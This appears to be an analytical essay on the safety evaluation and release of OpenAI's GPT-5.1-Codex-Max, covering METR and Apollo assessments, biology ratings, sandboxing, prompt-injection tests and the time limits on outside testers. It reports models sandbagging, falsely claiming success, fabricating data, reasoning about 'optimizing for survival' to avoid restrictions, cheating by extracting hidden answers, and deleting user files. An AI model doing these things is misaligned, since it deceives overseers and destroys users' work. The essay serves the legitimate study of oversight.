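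The reason was a METR study of Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's summary, METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A doubled rate of progress is also a different measure from researchers working ten times faster. Still, if much stronger models had produced only a doubling by late 2026, METR was very probably right that OpenAI's models wouldn't produce a tenfold speed-up by May.

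OpenAI's own ratings for self-improvement changed in the same period. In February 2026 it ruled out High for GPT-5.3-Codex. In June, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical but gave no verdict on High. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by September OpenAI was claiming its AI agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers worked. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November, so it first gave a model that rating between February and November 2026.

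### Sandbagging and false claims of success

A model that deliberately did badly on METR's tasks would make all these estimates too low. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily have recognised its tests as tests, so it read the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. It examined 81 transcripts from two versions of the model:

- 31 came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.
- 20 came from tests of whether a model can plan to subvert its overseers.
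- 30 came from staged dilemmas in which the model had a chance to blackmail someone, leak information or let someone die. It did none of these.

METR's monitor flagged seven runs for sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms.

This is fairly weak evidence, as METR acknowledged. Only the 31 RE-Bench transcripts came from ordinary tests of research ability, and the monitor detected 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial. If the model had sandbagged in one RE-Bench run out of 20, METR would have had nearly a 30% chance of finding nothing, even assuming the model always wrote down what it was doing.

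Apollo tested the model for deception, sabotage and scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share. It found the model's ability and tendency to scheme comparable to GPT-5's. The model sometimes made up data, broke rules, pretended to have completed tasks or denied what it had done. On certain tasks, it falsely claimed success and deliberately underperformed more often than GPT-5. OpenAI didn't publish the rates. Apollo thought the pattern might reflect a stronger tendency towards reward hacking, and concluded that the model probably couldn't cause a catastrophe by scheming.

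The two sets of findings are compatible. Apollo looked for situations in which the model would deceive, while the most relevant METR transcripts were of routine research tasks. A model can sandbag in the first setting without doing so in the second. False claims of success wouldn't have raised METR's estimate, since METR scored the work and not the model's account of it. Such claims matter more to someone who leaves the agent running overnight and reads only its final message.

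Apollo's results weaken one part of METR's case. METR argued that the model was unlikely to have the "capability or inclination" to seriously mislead METR without leaving evidence, but Apollo found that it sometimes had the inclination. METR's better argument was that its own estimate agreed with the model's scores on other tests, including SWE-bench Verified. To fake that agreement, the model would have had to hold back by a similar amount on many unrelated tests.

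Both problems persisted in later models. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on biology and chemistry questions even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. In some cases, it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested on its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

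## Why did OpenAI release it, and were the safeguards and outside tests adequate?

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because its rules allowed it to, given its own ratings of the model. It treated the model as High only in biology, where it already had safeguards, and planned to deal with hacking by monitoring the model's use. Those safeguards were probably enough for a coding tool that stays in its sandbox, though OpenAI published little evidence of how well they worked. The outside testers had too little time and too little independence from OpenAI to be a real check on the decision.

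### The case for release

OpenAI never set out its reasons in one place. Put together, the system card and OpenAI's launch post amount to this argument:

1. Given the model's ratings, the Preparedness Framework required no safeguards beyond those already in place for GPT-5.
2. OpenAI had run monitoring for hacking since GPT-5-Codex, had disrupted some attempts to misuse its models, and had seen no "meaningful increase in scaled abuse".
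3. Hacking skills also help defenders, so OpenAI preferred "iterative deployment": release the model, learn from how people use it, and update the safeguards.

Iterative deployment is a fairly good way to manage the risk of hacking. The model runs on OpenAI's servers, so the company can look for suspicious requests, ban accounts and tighten its rules as it learns. Iterative deployment would be a bad way to manage biological risks, because the first serious misuse could be a catastrophe and the safeguards have to work from the first day.

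The claim about abuse is the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI could only count the abuse it noticed, and at launch its record mostly covered earlier models. It also gave no figures for how much misuse its monitoring caught. In February 2026, OpenAI published figures for the monitor it used with GPT-5.3-Codex. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, that monitor caught 78% of the risky prompts and 89% of the risky responses, and the November system was probably no better.

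### Close to expert level in biology

Two of OpenAI's five biology tests are the most informative about the rating. One tests tacit knowledge, which people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. OpenAI wrote the test's multiple-choice questions with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and they cover every stage from the first idea for a biological weapon to its release. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77%, just under the experts' consensus score of 80%.

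The other is TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote 52 procedures from their own lab work, then made three questions from each by introducing a mistake and describing the failed result. The model has to find the mistake and fix it. OpenAI gave the test to 12 experts and used the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 40%, but that score counts refusals as successes. It is only about six questions out of 156 above the threshold, so the model's actual answers may not have reached it.

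The remaining tests gave mixed results. The model beat the median expert at troubleshooting virology experiments, fell short of the median expert at correcting published lab protocols, and refused all the long-form questions about biological threats. None of the five tests measured whether someone with basic training would get meaningfully further with the model's help, which is how the High threshold is defined. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway. This was the cautious choice, and it required little extra work because the safeguards already existed.

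Miles Brundage objected that refusals hide what a model can do. He wanted OpenAI to resume publishing results for a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because "the world also needs to know the pace of underlying capability progress". The framework calls for testing such a model, but the card contains no results from one.

OpenAI partly answers this in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, where it explained that it counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly, got 20 wrong and refused 10, OpenAI would treat its score as 80%, the highest it could have reached by answering everything. This keeps refusals from lowering a model's rating, but it doesn't measure progress. On the tacit-knowledge test, for example, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which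 made it look less capable than it was. If a model refuses every question, the method gives it 100% regardless of what it knows.

So Brundage was right about what the public could learn from the card, but the missing results probably didn't affect the release. Only a Critical rating would have changed the biology decision, and Mowshowitz, who reposted the objection, was confident that the model wasn't Critical.

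A more serious gap is that OpenAI didn't describe the biology safeguards in the card or report how well they worked with this model. It did report that the model resisted 96.7% of known jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules) in a test set, the same as GPT-5.1, but that test covered many kinds of harm. OpenAI later modelled its cyber monitoring on the biology controls it had built for ChatGPT agent. In the cyber version, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then checks whether each response is safe to show. OpenAI published nothing on whether the biology monitors work as well on a day-long coding session as on a chat.

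### The sandbox, and what users can switch off

Codex's main protection against accidents is its sandbox. On a user's computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox on the commands the agent runs, so it works even when the model makes a bad decision. By default, the sandbox blocks network access and lets the agent edit files only in the current project's workspace. In the cloud version, the agent works in an isolated container on OpenAI's servers and can't reach the user's machine.

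Users can loosen both limits. For each project, they can let the agent visit chosen sites or the whole internet, and they can approve running a command with full access if it fails inside the sandbox. OpenAI launched the cloud version without an option for internet access, then added one because users asked for it. An agent often needs to download missing software, for instance. OpenAI still recommended keeping the restrictions on.

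In *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, Mowshowitz called the network block necessary but "highly annoying in practice", and expected many users to start approving commands more or less blindly. The model's main selling point, long-running work, makes this more likely, because someone who wants an agent to work overnight has a good reason to grant permissions in advance.

Sandboxing was weaker on Windows. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI had trained to work in Windows, but Codex applied a sandbox by default only on Mac and Linux. To get a sandbox, Windows users had to choose an experimental one or run Codex through Microsoft's Linux subsystem. By December, OpenAI was listing Windows among the systems with a sandbox by default.

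Some later evidence suggests that the sandbox matters. In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data. Matt Shumer, chief executive of OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup task, and the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database. Vaughan (2026) found in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported case involved full access with no sandbox. This is the pattern one would expect if the sandbox works, but these are anecdotes about a later model, and people who turn the sandbox off may also give their agents riskier jobs.

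The sandbox can't protect the project's own files, because the agent has to be able to change them. Users depend on the model's training to keep those files safe.

### Training against malware, hijacking and deletion

OpenAI trained the model against three kinds of harm and tested each one:

| Test | codex-1 (earlier model) | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
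| Refuses to write malware | 0.98 | 1.00 | not given | 1.00 |
| Ignores prompt injection | 0.98 | 0.98 | not given | 1.00 |
| Avoids destructive actions | not given | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or a code file. A successful attack could make the agent leak the user's code or plant a security hole in it. OpenAI's test included attempts to make the model abandon its task or print "HACKED!" as its final answer.

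Mowshowitz argued that perfect scores meant the tests were too easy. Nobody claims to have solved prompt injection, and a perfect malware score should worry OpenAI unless it believes that nobody can use Codex to write malware efficiently. This is right. Even 100 straight passes can't rule out a failure rate of about 3%, because a model that fails that often still has about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). OpenAI didn't publish the number of test cases. Real attackers can also retry and design attacks unlike those in the test.

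The lower score on destructive actions is more informative. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to destroy data when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. For example, if the user changes a line in a file the agent is rewriting, the agent may treat the unfamiliar line as an error and reset the file, erasing the user's work.

To train this behavior out of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had another model simulate a user who made conflicting edits during practice tasks, and rewarded GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for finishing without undoing them. The failure rate on the resulting test fell from 30% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 25% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though OpenAI didn't show how much of the drop came from the new training.

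The test measures whether the model preserves users' changes, and a score of 0.75 suggests that it often fails when edits conflict. If the test is representative and each conflict is independent, the model would get through five conflicts without a failure only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Many sessions contain no conflicting edits, so the score doesn't mean that the model destroys something in a quarter of ordinary sessions. Anyone editing alongside the agent would be safer with a separate copy saved beforehand.

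OpenAI also ran chat-based safety tests. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max matched or beat GPT-5.1 Thinking in 12 of 13 categories, but scored 0.519 on mental health, compared with 0.684 for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI discounted all these results because it didn't intend the model for general conversation, and it had built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly. That's a fair reason not to delay a coding tool, but it doesn't explain the lower mental health score. In December, OpenAI listed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 0.597 in that category, without explaining the change, and GPT-5.2-Codex at 0.896.

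### METR's two weeks

METR's timetable was tight:

| November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4th | METR got access to an early version of the model |
| 5th | METR got access to that version's written reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7th | METR received a second version |
| 10th | OpenAI answered the most critical questions |
| 11th | METR learned that the second version was final |
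| 12th | METR learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun its tests |
| 14th | METR sent OpenAI a draft report |
| 19th | OpenAI released the model |

METR collected its main results after the bug notice, when it had two days until the draft and a week until the release. That is very little time to test a model promoted for its ability to work for a day at a stretch, and it helps explain why METR's comparison of scaffolds was only preliminary.

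METR did not assess misuse, biological risk or the model's alignment. Its GPT-5 assessment had covered the risk that a model might sabotage work inside OpenAI, but this one left out most of that risk, partly because a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with OpenAI.

METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. Informally, the two understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR reported changing none of its conclusions or its tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight". METR doesn't take payment for these evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though it does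 accept model access and free usage from AI companies.

OpenAI's power to veto publication makes a favourable report weaker evidence, even if OpenAI never used the veto, because readers might never have seen an unfavourable one. The effect is probably modest here. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public access, and it had already reported on GPT-5, so people would have noticed if it had published no report this time.

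The card includes no outside tests of the biology safeguards, although biology was the only area OpenAI treated as High. A later case suggests what such tests might have found. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI reported that the institute built a single-message jailbreak that worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests when given up to 200 attempts.

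### Was the card rushed?

Brundage saw "a pretty rushed vibe" in OpenAI's recent system cards and hoped its Safety and Security Committee was asking why OpenAI couldn't have waited a few more days for Irregular to try compaction. Mowshowitz suggested OpenAI should at least publish what it had, state that it judged the model safe to release, and revise the card once it had the full results. He still thought the card was substantially better than Google's for Gemini 3, which he believed obscured many key results and didn't seem to have robust tests behind it.

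The criticism that OpenAI rushed the release seems fair. Irregular ran short of time, and METR got its bug notice a week before launch. Publishing first and revising later is reasonable for results that can't change the decision, such as helpful-only biology scores, but less so for Irregular's tests, which bore directly on whether the model had High cybersecurity capability. A few days' delay would have done OpenAI little harm, since its customers already had GPT-5.1-Codex.

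OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied to either critic directly. On launch day, its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argued that outside assessments "protect against blind spots" and build trust, which makes the time limits harder to defend. Six months later, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledged that many earlier evaluations had treated models like chatbots, a problem similar to testing a long-running agent without full use of compaction.

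The next two Codex cards fixed some of the faults:

| Fault in November | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular made only limited use of compaction | Fixed | Fixed, with compaction every 100,000 tokens |
| No helpful-only results in biology | Not fixed | Not fixed, but OpenAI gave refusal rates |
| Malware test too easy | New cyber tests, with scores of 92% and 94% | Further cyber tests, plus attacks by hired experts |
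| Prompt-injection test too easy | No score given | No score given |
| Destructive actions avoided only 75% of the time | 76% | 88% |

The last figure comes from Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, which notes that it still left a 12% failure rate. By then, OpenAI had also told the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. Mowshowitz proposed adding a simpler step, in which the model stops to check its reasoning before running any of the few commands that cause most of the serious losses.

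Outside testing of autonomy and deception became less consistent. OpenAI included no results from METR or Apollo in the December card, and only Apollo's in February. METR's public list shows no further assessment in partnership with OpenAI until GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Part of the reason may be that METR, which had previously focused on single models, planned in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) to assess whole companies periodically. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6 The System Card* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card still lacked a lot of what Anthropic includes in its own cards.
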